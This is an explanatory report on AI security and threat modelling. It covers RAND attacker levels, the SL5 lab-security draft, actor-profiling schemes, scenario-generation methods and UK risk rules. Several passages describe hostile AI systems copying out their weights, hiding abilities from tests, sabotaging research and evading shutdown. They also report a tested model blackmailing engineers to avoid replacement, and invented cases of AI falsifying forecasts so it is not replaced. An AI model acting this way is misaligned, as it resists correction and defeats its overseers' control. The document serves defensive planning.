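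Security Level 1 covers amateur attempts, Level 2 opportunistic professionals, and Level 3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as a major state's intelligence agency, and Level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the best of them. These classes of actor differ in headcount, expertise, equipment, budget and time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the opportunistic professional as one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. The top class has around 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

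The same intelligence agency can be a Level 4 or a Level 5 actor, depending on how much it wants the target. So a company has to ask both whether a state might attack and how high its models would rank among that state's targets. That ranking could change when the company trains a better model.

Unlike the nuclear regulator, RAND describes its attackers without considering what the defender can manage. A company may therefore learn that it cannot withstand the attacker it is worried about. But RAND does not tell companies which attacker to plan for. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five classes to research know-how, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. It describes the protection that a given insight would probably need against a given class of attacker, and also leaves the choice of attacker to the reader.

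That choice can go wrong even when the scale is sound. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Zhang quotes, covers people who might use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company reasons that those who would gain the most have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to be as capable of stealing a model as the cybercrime syndicates RAND describes. This is plausible, but a state could steal the model for some other purpose and then lose control of it, and the weaker group would get the model without stealing it.

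### A standard for the strongest states

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the requirements for Security Level 5 (SL5). They belong to a non-profit task force that worked with staff from AI labs, government security specialists and data centre companies.

They assume an opponent in RAND's top class, whose members have skills years ahead of anything public and can use access their state has built up over decades. The main site they consider is an AI lab close to automating its own research. At that point, its models may be worth more as researchers than as products, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal them or stop the lab from using them.

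Under the draft, the lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. It keeps the weights on this network in "enclaves", each in a single building, which run only code that staff have tested and approved. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. For example, if the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 100 kilobytes per second, copying them out would take about 116 days, even if the thief used the whole connection and nobody noticed.

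This limit works against a spy, a bribed engineer or an AI system that tries to copy itself, and the lab doesn't need to know which of them it is facing. But it requires the weights to be much larger than the results that staff legitimately need to take out. The limit also makes training one model at several sites harder, and perhaps impractical, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

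Other requirements cover buildings, people and suppliers. Rooms need shielding to stop electronic signals from leaking out, and two authorised people must always be present. The AI chips must protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer they are plugged into. Staff undergo background checks, which are stricter for those with more access. The lab must also inspect its hardware for tampering and screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt its models.

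The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange. A lab can't put up a shielded building during a crisis, and chip designers need to know the security requirements before they send a design to the factory. The task force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft leaves out many ordinary security measures because they can wait for a later version, not because they matter less.

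Models could still need this protection before it is available if either of two forecasts cited by Thiergart and colleagues is right. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive has suggested that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor on its own.

It is also uncertain whether the protection would work. Thiergart and colleagues aim for security that could "plausibly" thwart such an opponent, but they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a major state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* addresses the narrower task of protecting sites that only run finished models. Its design gives up flexibility for security by using one-way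 data links and fixed software.

### Profiling an opponent with six attributes

RAND's classes combine skill, staff, money and time into a single scale, but many opponents are strong in some respects and weak in others. A lone scientist may have a lot of knowledge and patience but almost no money. Zhang therefore rates six attributes separately, each in four or five tiers.

Zhang developed the scheme after finding that AI companies describe their opponents vaguely. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers as of April 2026 and collected every description of people who might misuse their models for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only of "low-skilled"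 or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe any actors. Only Google DeepMind named states as the attackers.

The study shows that two companies can both report that a model is safe while having very different hostile actors in mind. It does not show that the other companies ignore states, because it looked at misuse and not at the theft of models. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting the limits is also difficult.

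The table compares two opponents on the six attributes. The lone researcher is one of Zhang's examples. The intelligence service is the opponent from the SL5 standard, rated with Zhang's tiers.

| Attribute | What it covers | Radicalised graduate researcher | Intelligence service on a top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill at running and changing AI models | 2 of 5: can run a model independently | 5 of 5: can do things experts thought impossible |
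| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field without AI | 3 of 5: some specific expertise | 5 of 5: mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Size and structure of the group | 1 of 5: works alone | 5 of 5: an institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | 2 of 4: a shared university laboratory | 4 of 4: large permanent facilities |
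| Financial capacity | Money to buy more | 1 of 5: under $1,000 | 5 of 5: over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Time spent, including preparation | 4 of 5: one to six months | 5 of 5: over six months |

A profile like this can change how a company tests its models. The researcher already knows the subject, so quizzing the model on facts would reveal little. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and using volunteers with doctorates instead of undergraduates. For the intelligence service, a realistic test would need many people, a long period and a large budget. Zhang cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that AI models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A low-budget test can therefore make a model look less useful to a well-funded attacker than it is.

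The scheme distinguishes weak actors better than strong ones. Its top financial tier begins at $10 million, so it groups the $1 billion state operation with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that spent roughly $69 million in today's money on making nerve gas. Zhang calls this tier preliminary because there is little evidence about very expensive operations, and designed the scheme so that others can add tiers, which anyone planning for a major state should do.

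The ratings also involve more judgement than the tiers suggest. Zhang describes the graduate researcher as having minimal experience of AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, which sounds like the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but the profile uses the next tier up, which is for people who can run their own models. Two careful planners could easily disagree by a tier on each attribute.

AI also changes what an opponent can do after the planner has written the profile. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices who had only internet search. That doesn't make a novice an expert, since hands-on laboratory skill is harder to get from a chatbot, but planners should still rate the person and the available tools together, and repeat the rating when better models come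 out.

### Describing a hostile AI system by its abilities

Planners can specify a hostile AI system in much the same way. They can state what it can do and see which defences would still hold, even if it plans better than people do and nobody can write down its plan. Five attributes cover most of what matters: how fast it works, how many copies of it can run, what it can already access, how skilled it is at particular tasks, and how well it can hide its actions.

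Suppose a planner assumes a system that works ten times as fast as a person and runs as 1,000 copies. It has the permissions of an ordinary engineer, the hacking skills of a good professional, and enough self-control to behave normally whenever it detects a test. People work about 40 hours a week and the copies can work all 168, so together the copies would do as many hours' worth of work as 42,000 people. That is far more working hours than the 1,000 people in RAND's top class could supply, although the system starts with no money, spies or buildings.

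The comparison overstates what the AI system can do, because many tasks cannot be divided among thousands of workers and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. But it shows why a scale based on headcount and budget may rank an AI system far too low. It also raises the questions of whether staff will notice in time to cancel the system's permissions if it can do a week of an engineer's work in an afternoon, and who can shut down all the copies if they run on rented computers.

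Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI system that works against its developer as a kind of insider. They expect defences against states to help with this threat too, but their first draft has no measures specific to it. The overlap seems to be only partial. A limit on outgoing data would slow down a system trying to copy out its own weights, as it would a spy. But background checks are useless against software, and a rule that two people must approve an action fails if both use advice from the same model. An AI system could also sabotage the lab's research without leaving the enclave, because the research results are supposed to leave.

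Specifying the hostile actor's abilities, rather than writing its plan, prevents readers from dismissing the threat by finding a flaw in one imagined attack. It also lets planners change one attribute at a time. They might find that their defence works against 1,000 copies of the AI system but not against a single copy with an administrator's permissions, in which case restricting permissions is more urgent than limiting computing power. The specification can also guide whoever plays the AI system in an exercise.

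Choosing the values is still somewhat arbitrary. Intelligence agencies can estimate the limit of a state's budget, but there is no similar basis for choosing 1,000 copies over 100,000. Tests can measure some skills, but if a system can conceal its abilities, the results only show the least it can do. The list may also leave out the ability that turns out to matter most. A list written ten years ago, for example, might not have included the ability to win people's affection. A list of abilities also can't show how likely the system is to use them against anyone.

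It therefore seems better to use several levels of strength than to argue over the right one. Zhang allows a range of tiers when a planner is unsure, and the same approach would work here. Planners can start with a system they can confidently contain, then increase its speed, access or concealment until the defence fails. They learn more from finding that point than from testing the defence against one arbitrary opponent, and they can compare it with the abilities of each new model.

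### Signs that the opponent is too weak

An assumed opponent whose strength matches the existing defence is a warning sign. The nuclear regulator matches the two openly and for a legal reason, but a company can do it without noticing, for instance by assuming that attackers will use only methods its software can detect. If the defence beats every opponent the planners have tried, they probably haven't tried a strong enough one.

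A scenario is also suspect if its attacker stays the same while the target becomes more valuable. A thief who would not spend $10 million to steal a chatbot might spend it to steal a model that can automate AI research. A company that last revised its assumed attacker two models ago is probably preparing for a less determined attacker than the one it will face.

Vague descriptions can also hide an assumption that the opponent is weak. If a plan mentions "sophisticated actors" but gives no budget, staff or time, its testers will tend to imagine an attacker they have the resources to simulate. Outsiders can at least see and criticise an explicit exclusion, like the one Anthropic wrote into its security policy for some of the strongest attackers.

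Finally, some plans are out of date because they give AI only to the defender. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents throughout cyber attacks, from reconnaissance to data theft. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run a large espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90 percent of the tactical work on its own.

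## Writing scenarios beyond the first ones that come to mind

Once planners have decided how strong an opponent to assume, they need situations to put it in. The first ones that come to mind are usually ones they have recently read about. To find others, planners can combine features systematically, work backwards from a disaster, hire outsiders, borrow from history or ask language models. There is good evidence that some of these methods produce more scenarios, but much less evidence that the extra scenarios are useful.

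### Combining features in a grid

The systematic method, which the Centre for Future Generations used with its nine yes-or-no questions, is to list every combination of answers and discard those that make no sense. This can produce too many combinations to review. Ten dimensions on which futures could differ, with five values each, give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Reviewing them at one a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years.

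Checking pairs of values is quicker than checking whole scenarios. Ten dimensions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to check. If two values cannot occur together, planners can discard all 390,625 scenarios that contain both. But a wrong decision removes just as many. One such decision led the Centre to discard the scenarios with a hostile AI system that defenders might beat.

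Mengesha and colleagues limit the number of scenarios by using only three dimensions, which they call axes, for each class of threat. Each axis has two values, so each class has eight cells. The four classes in their pilot study would give 32 scenarios if every cell were filled. They report totals of 28 and 29 in different places in the paper, so a few cells seem to be empty.

For loss of control, the axes are whether the AI is held by a few actors or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The table gives invented examples for this grid.

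| Who has the AI, and does it improve itself? | Tangible harm | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Few hands, no self-improvement | An AI system that runs a country's power grid blocks its engineers' commands and causes blackouts. | An AI system in a finance ministry falsifies its forecasts so that officials will not replace it. |
| Few hands, self-improvement | A lab's AI system designs a more capable successor, which takes over automated factories. | A lab's AI system gives each successor its own hidden goals, and the safety tests find nothing. |
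| Widely spread, no self-improvement | Copies of a freely available model take over rented computers and disrupt hospitals. | Personal assistants on millions of phones turn their owners against any limits on AI. |
| Widely spread, self-improvement | Copies on private computers improve one another and cause blackouts faster than engineers can repair the damage. | AI systems at hundreds of companies redesign one another until nobody can understand or reverse their decisions about jobs and loans. |

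Half of these cells involve AI that has not improved itself, so the grid makes planners think about less capable hostile systems. The finance ministry's system is a good example. The scenario is undramatic, and a ministry that kept a second set of figures could catch the system.

Another of the method's rules makes such cases less likely to be kept. If several scenarios fit the same cell, Mengesha and colleagues keep the most severe one, which will tend to favour opponents that nobody could stop. Planners who want to find out whether preparation helps could keep two scenarios per cell, the worst one and one that the defender might survive.

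The biggest weakness is the choice of axes, which leaves out the opponent's strength. Across the four classes, Mengesha and colleagues use six axes: the three above, plus whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor has authority to use the AI in that way, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The cyber grid would look complete even if all its deliberate attacks came from criminal gangs and none from a major state. Adding strength as a fourth axis to that grid would double its cells to 16, which still seems manageable.

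The pilot study provides some evidence that varying the axes is worthwhile. Scenarios in the same threat class differed in the response they needed about as much as scenarios in different classes did. Mengesha and colleagues also compared their scenarios with the five futures that the Government Office for Science described. Every scenario could happen in at least two of those futures, but the collection fitted "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn", so the grid did not remove a leaning towards rapid progress.

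Mengesha and colleagues took all their scenarios from published sources, so their grid organises ideas that people already had. An empty cell can prompt someone to think of a new scenario, but only in terms of the features already on the axes. The researchers admit that a different team would have drawn a different grid.

### Working backwards from a disaster

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team assumes that its plan has already failed. Each member privately writes down why before the group discusses the answers. This makes it easier to raise an embarrassing possibility, because everyone has been told to explain a failure and nobody has to argue that one is likely.

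Banks use a similar method called a reverse stress test, in which a bank assumes it has collapsed and looks for shocks that could have caused it. An ordinary stress test starts with a shock, such as a recession, and checks whether the bank would survive.

An AI company could start from a specific failure, such as being unable to shut down its own model for a week. It would then list what a shutdown depends on, such as staff with the authority to order it, working controls, and a complete record of where copies are running. For each item, it would ask how an accident, a state, an insider or the model itself could take it away. The company might find, for example, that only two people can give the order and that they often travel together, which is a weakness whoever the opponent is.

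In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the Harvard and OpenAI computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) works backwards on a much larger scale. He supposes that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and considers possible causes. These include misuse, loss of control, a takeover by a few people within a democracy, authoritarian states gaining power over democracies, and a catch-all called "hot mess", in which many lesser problems add up to a disaster. Barak thinks that a hot mess is the most likely cause if things do go badly, and compares it to the First World War, a four-year global conflict that no party had intended.

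Barak also describes how a hot mess might unfold. People blame AI for job losses, opposition slows the building of data centres, and computing power becomes scarce. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and restricts new models to the labs and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

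This is more useful than a category marked "other", which people tend to underestimate when nothing is written under it. Unlike most scenarios, Barak's also shows how a strong actor might become hostile and where someone could have interrupted that process. A scenario that begins with a Chinese or American attack leaves the hostility unexplained.

But most of Barak's causes are familiar. The essay notes that many AI companies' safety policies already cover catastrophic cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. Working backwards seems better at revealing how known problems could combine than at finding new ones. It also needs a specific disaster to start from, because almost anything could explain "AI went badly".

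Companies work backwards too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes how Meta identifies catastrophic outcomes and then maps what could cause them. The reviewers recommend setting out the individual steps more precisely, for example with fault trees, like the one for a car that will not start, or with event trees, which branch forward from a first event to its possible results.

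Meta sets its risk thresholds by how far its AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. This test is sensible for deciding whether to release a model. But a major state can do many harmful things without Meta's help, so its attacks may count for little under the test. A government that borrowed its scenarios from companies could end up planning for too few strong hostile actors.

Tree diagrams might also help planners notice missing steps in a scenario, because they require planners to draw every link between the source of the danger and the final harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published AI risk scenarios usually leave out part of this chain and tend to cover a single field, such as cyber attacks or biology.

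It is hard to tell whether a premortem has worked, because a longer list of causes is not necessarily a better one. An organisation could test the method by planting faults in a plan and checking whether a team that does a premortem finds more of them than a team that does an ordinary review.

### Outsiders and commissioned fiction

A red team is a group that takes the opponent's side and looks for ways to defeat a plan. Like outside reviewers, it should write down its own ideas before it sees the planners' list. It should also report to someone other than the planners.

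France's armed forces ministry launched the Red Team Défense in 2019. ITPro's *French army will employ sci-fi writers to predict cyber threats* describes the original plan, in which four or five science fiction writers and futurists would propose disruptive scenarios, partly by role-playing as state attackers and terrorist groups. By 2021 the team had ten writers and artists, according to Defense News' *French sci-fi writers set out to scare the military establishment* (2021). Université PSL, which oversees their work, says they collaborate with scientists and officers on threats France might face between 2030 and 2060.

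A second group, the blue team, gives the ideas structure and suggests which are worth developing, as the programme's founder, Emmanuel Chiva, explained in The Connexion's *French sci-fi writers imagine future wars so the army can prepare*. One published scenario has pirate nations. In another, an implant instantly gives people new skills, which makes it possible to create a huge army. In a third, fortifications are so effective that armies can no longer attack, and wars freeze.

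Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of this improved French defence. The ministry classified all the topics for 2021, and even a list of scenarios would not show whether they had changed anyone's plans. A researcher at the Norwegian peace institute PRIO was struck by the strangeness of some of the output and the complete lack of critical debate about it. The researcher also raised concerns about the effect on democracy and on relations between civilians and the military.

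The ministry asked for disruptive ideas, so strangeness is a weak objection to them. A bigger risk is that the people choosing between the ideas think like the officers who rejected the hijacked-airliner exercise before September 11. The ministry could guard against this by keeping the rejected scenarios and having different people review them every year or two.

Threatcasting, a method developed at Arizona State University and used by the US Army's cyber institute, links the fiction more closely to decisions. Small groups hear from experts and then write about a person living through a threat roughly ten years from now. They then work backwards to identify what a government, company or army could have done to prevent or recover from the threat, and which early signs it could have noticed. Focusing on one person helps participants think about ordinary life, such as how somebody would buy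 food if no payment system could be trusted.

Stories are still a poor guide to what will happen. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that most stories are far too specific to be probable, and that they have short, simple chains of cause and effect, while real events have many causes. Carpenter and colleagues' method of "dark speculation" addresses the first problem by having analysts estimate the likelihood and damage of each imagined catastrophe. Planners can also remove the details once a story has served its purpose. The French implant is unlikely to exist by 2060, but a more general version, "an opponent trains a large force much faster than we thought possible", is worth considering, particularly if the force consists of AI systems.

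### Borrowing from history

Real disasters tend to involve more complicated chains of events than fictional ones. A planner can pick one from history, write down what made it possible, and look for an equivalent involving AI. In 1914, for example, alliances and mobilisation timetables left governments little time to back down. An equivalent might be automated cyber defences that retaliate against another country's systems before the two governments have spoken.

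A planner's conclusions can depend on what they compare AI to. Barak discusses whether a pause in AI development would give society time to adapt, and points out that countries reacted quickly to Covid-19 but have been slow to act on climate change. A planner who considers only the pandemic will therefore expect governments to respond faster to an AI crisis than one who considers only climate change. It is better to use at least two comparisons that suggest opposite conclusions, and to list how AI differs from each. Britain's preparations for influenza are an example of relying too much on one comparison.

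History has many examples of hostile states, but none of a hostile AI system that can outthink people. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected groups of past events that might be comparable to such a system, while acknowledging that it would be "in a real sense unprecedented". There are also no past examples of human extinction, the worst outcome, because nobody would be left to study it.

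### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can write a thousand scenarios in an afternoon, but many of them may be nearly the same. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to each of more than 70 models, 50 times per question. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8.

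Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Planners who ask several models may therefore get less variety than they expect.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same question share a topic and a style, so they score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. The original study found that nearly all models called time a river or a weaver when they wrote a metaphor about it. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found 37 different comparisons, although 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river.

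This may reflect people as much as models, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues did collect a small set of human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Anyone who collects scenarios from the public will have the same problem.

Better instructions help to some extent. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a startling poet, or to work out what most models would say and say something else. Among answers that could be classified, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

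A planner would probably do better to ask for a list of 20 different ways a crisis could begin than to ask for one way 20 times. Some answers in the study offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those answers. However, the study was not designed to test whether asking for lists works better, and most of the lists came from five models.

Neither study looked at crisis scenarios. Another study, *IDEAFix* (2026), found that different models' ideas were very similar and leaned heavily towards digital and technological solutions. If their ideas about threats lean the same way, models will suggest plenty of cyber attacks but too few threats that rely on people, such as bribing officials. Planners can correct for this by asking for those scenarios separately.

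Another technique for getting more varied scenarios to test AI models, used in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), is to hide earlier scenarios from the model that writes new ones, since it might otherwise produce minor variations on them. A separate step checks the results for variety. However, the writing model does get a few examples to start from, and these could also narrow what it writes.

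### When to stop looking

At some point, another scenario is no longer worth the effort. A statistical method from wartime codebreaking can help planners decide when. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out formally, uses the number of things that appear exactly once in a sample:

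chance that the next submission is new ≈ mechanisms seen exactly once / total submissions

Suppose 60 people independently submit one scenario each, and planners sort the scenarios by how the catastrophe comes about. If 15 of these mechanisms appear only once, the chance that the next submission describes a new one is about 15/60, or 25 percent.

If one of the 60 submissions is picked at random, the chance that its mechanism is missing from the other 59 is exactly 15 in 60, because 15 submissions have a mechanism that appears in no other submission. The chance that a 61st submission has a new mechanism is about the same.

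With a 25 percent chance that the next submission adds something new, it makes sense to continue. If the planners had 200 submissions and only six mechanisms that appeared once, the chance would be 3 percent. They could then switch to a different group, such as police officers instead of AI researchers. If the new group also only repeats what is on the list, they have a better reason to stop altogether.

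The estimate is rough with so few submissions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the largest error to expect. For a sample of N submissions, with 95 percent confidence, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(80)/N)

of the true value. With 60 submissions, that is 67 percentage points, so the formula guarantees only that the true chance is below about 92 percent. A guarantee of 10 points would take about 2,600 submissions. The formula has to cover the worst possible case, and the actual error will usually be much smaller, but planners should not treat 25 percent as clearly different from 20 or 30.

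The method also assumes that the submissions are drawn independently from the same pool. If the writers talk to one another, or half of them ask the same chatbot, fewer mechanisms will appear only once and planners will stop too early. Planners should also agree on the categories before they start counting, because the list will soon look complete if they put every cyber attack under one mechanism.

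Most importantly, the estimate measures the writers' imagination, not the world. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses the same mathematics to estimate how often an AI system will meet situations that its data barely cover. Those data are observations of the world, so they can reveal something about how much of the world they miss. Scenarios come from people's heads, so if all 60 writers overlook the same danger, it has no effect on the estimate, which could fall to zero while the danger remains. A strong hostile actor makes this worse because it does not choose its attacks at random. If it knows what defenders expect, it has a reason to do something else.

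### Giving ideas to opponents

Publishing a new scenario may give the idea to someone who wants to carry it out. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will cause harm. France classified its 2021 topics for this reason. According to Defense News, Chiva told a conference that the ministry did not want to "expose our vulnerabilities or give ideas to our opponents".

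Mengesha and colleagues think the benefits of their collection outweigh this risk. Its scenarios all come from published sources, it describes what governments need to do rather than how to carry out an attack, and an opponent could work out the gaps in a government's defences anyway. They add that allies can share such a collection easily because it contains no secret intelligence.

A major state has probably already thought of most published scenarios, but weak misusers may lack the idea that a scenario would give them. Publishing scenarios about strong opponents may therefore be safer than publishing scenarios about weak ones, if the attacks described require a state's resources.

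The argument that a scenario contains only public information also gets weaker as the methods in this section improve, because a red team may think of something new. Planners could publish the opponent's capabilities, the resulting damage and the required response, but restrict the steps of the attack. A hospital, for example, can prepare to work for two weeks without its computers even if it never learns how the attacker got in.

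### Whether stories about hostile AI make AI worse

Language models learn from text that includes stories and scenarios about AI turning against people. If models learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave, writing about hostile AI could help create it.

The idea got a lot of attention in May 2026 because of an experiment with Anthropic's Claude. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model sometimes threatened engineers in a fictional test when given information that they might replace it. Euronews (2026) quoted Anthropic as believing that the behavior originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

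The research behind this statement is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and did not cover situations in which the model could use tools and act on its own. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way it had learned that AI characters act, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they report that the model behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AI behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

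This shows that good stories can help, but it doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem. A medicine can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of medicine. In October, the news site Silicon Canals (2026) corrected one of its articles, which had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by training small language models from scratch on different texts. They then gave the models questions with two actions to choose from, one misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. They had written millions of documents about AI in situations like those in one set of questions, and held back a second set that had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

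| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly makes a difference, and the good examples had by far the largest effect. Adding bad examples had a fairly small effect, and none on the questions without matching documents. Removing text had a larger effect than adding bad examples, but the filter took out most discussion of AI, not just the hostile stories, so it is hard to say which part of the removed text mattered.

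Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same additional training in being helpful and safe. Surprisingly, the model that had read the extra bad examples ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later, but they also found that other ways of adding the bad examples did cause lasting harm.

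A single government report is also very unlikely to change how a model behaves, because it contains so little text. The added documents about bad behaviour came to about 5.5 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A scenario of 30,000 words is roughly 40,000 tokens, so the experiment used more than 100,000 times as much text. A famous scenario adds more text by prompting many articles and discussions, and *AI 2027* was one of the sources for the test questions.

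Leaving hostile AI out of scenarios for this reason would therefore be a mistake. AI companies can add good examples to their training text, which seems to work much better than removing bad ones. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, similarly wants to improve the stories that models learn from. Scenario writers could help by including some AI systems that accept a shutdown or report a dangerous order.

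A more practical danger is that models will learn about the defences. Silicon Canals notes that later Claude models may have read descriptions of the blackmail test during training, so a good result could mean only that the model recognised the test. Similarly, a published scenario could reveal to a hostile AI system which signs its operators are watching for. Planners can describe the crisis in public but keep the exact tests and warning signs out of any text a model might read.

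## Deciding which extreme cases to leave out

A thorough search produces more scenarios than anyone can prepare for, so planners need rules for dropping some. These rules matter most for extreme cases, which tend to be unlikely, hard to estimate or both. The UK's National Risk Register is a good example because the government explains its method and a public inquiry has released some of the internal guidance.

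### Britain's rules

The UK government published the latest register in July 2026. Of its 95 risks, 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. It covers hostile states well. The government's guide highlights conventional attacks on infrastructure and deliberate disruption of satellites, and the register also describes a conventional attack on the British mainland or on a NATO ally. The public version omits some highly sensitive risks.

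The internal assessment behind the register is called the National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released Cabinet Office guidance, apparently for the 2019 assessment, that sets out four tests for including a risk:

- It must be a civil emergency in law or a serious threat to national security.
- There must be a credible possibility that it will happen within two years.
- It must be able to cause considerable harm and be difficult to respond to.
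- It should represent a type of risk, so that the assessment does not fill up with scenarios that have very similar consequences.

Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment excludes risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The guidance gives the same figure, but a risk can also qualify if there is credible evidence that potential attackers have the intent and capability to carry out the attack, and that the UK is vulnerable to it. An attack by a hostile state can therefore be included without anyone showing that it meets the likelihood threshold. Critics who mention only the threshold make the rules sound stricter about such attacks than they are.

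The floor is also quite low. A constant risk of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to about 0.1 percent over a century. In one place, the guidance wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001 percent instead of 0.001 percent. A department that relied on that percentage would include risks as unlikely as 1 in 10 million.

The government has changed its method since then. The 2019 assessment looked two years ahead for every risk, according to *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (Hargreaves, 2023), a senior Cabinet Office official's evidence to the inquiry. The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied the 2023 register, gives the current period as five years for accidents and natural hazards. The 2026 guide's account of the method doesn't mention a minimum likelihood. If the old minimum still applies, the lowest likelihood band runs from about 0.005 to 0.2 percent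 over five years, so one accident in that band could be 40 times as likely as another.

For each risk, officials assess only the reasonable worst-case scenario. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, calls this a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to that committee, Hilton, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that officials also consider what the government can reasonably prepare for. For example, they based the influenza scenario on what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". American nuclear regulators openly make a similar choice about attackers, but Hilton found that the register doesn't make the choice clear to readers.

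The impact scale is also capped. In the version Hilton describes, the top score of 5 started at about 1,000 deaths. If the scale had continued in the same pattern, Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8, and a disaster that killed everyone in the UK would have scored 11. Instead, both score 5. This does little harm when officials compare floods with train crashes, but it hides how much worse the most extreme cases would be, which is the main reason to worry about them.

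### Applying the rules to an escaped AI model

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. In a mild version, the developer and the cloud providers shut down every copy within days. In a severe version, the copies evade shutdown and cause weeks of blackouts. The table gives an unofficial interpretation of how the published rules apply to each version.

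| Rule | Mild version | Severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a sudden event that needs an emergency response? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a civil emergency or a serious threat to national security? | Arguable, since it has hurt nobody | Yes |
| Is it likely enough? | Probably | Unclear |
| Would it cause considerable harm? | Probably not | Yes |
| Do its consequences differ from those of risks already listed? | No, they resemble a small cyber attack | No, they resemble a national power outage |

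The mild version would probably fail because it does too little damage. The severe version does plenty of damage, but its likelihood depends on several guesses. Suppose the chance of an escape is 1 in 100 a year, the chance that the copies then evade shutdown is 1 in 20, and the chance that they go on to cause long blackouts is 1 in 50. The likelihood of the whole scenario is

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/100,000 a year,

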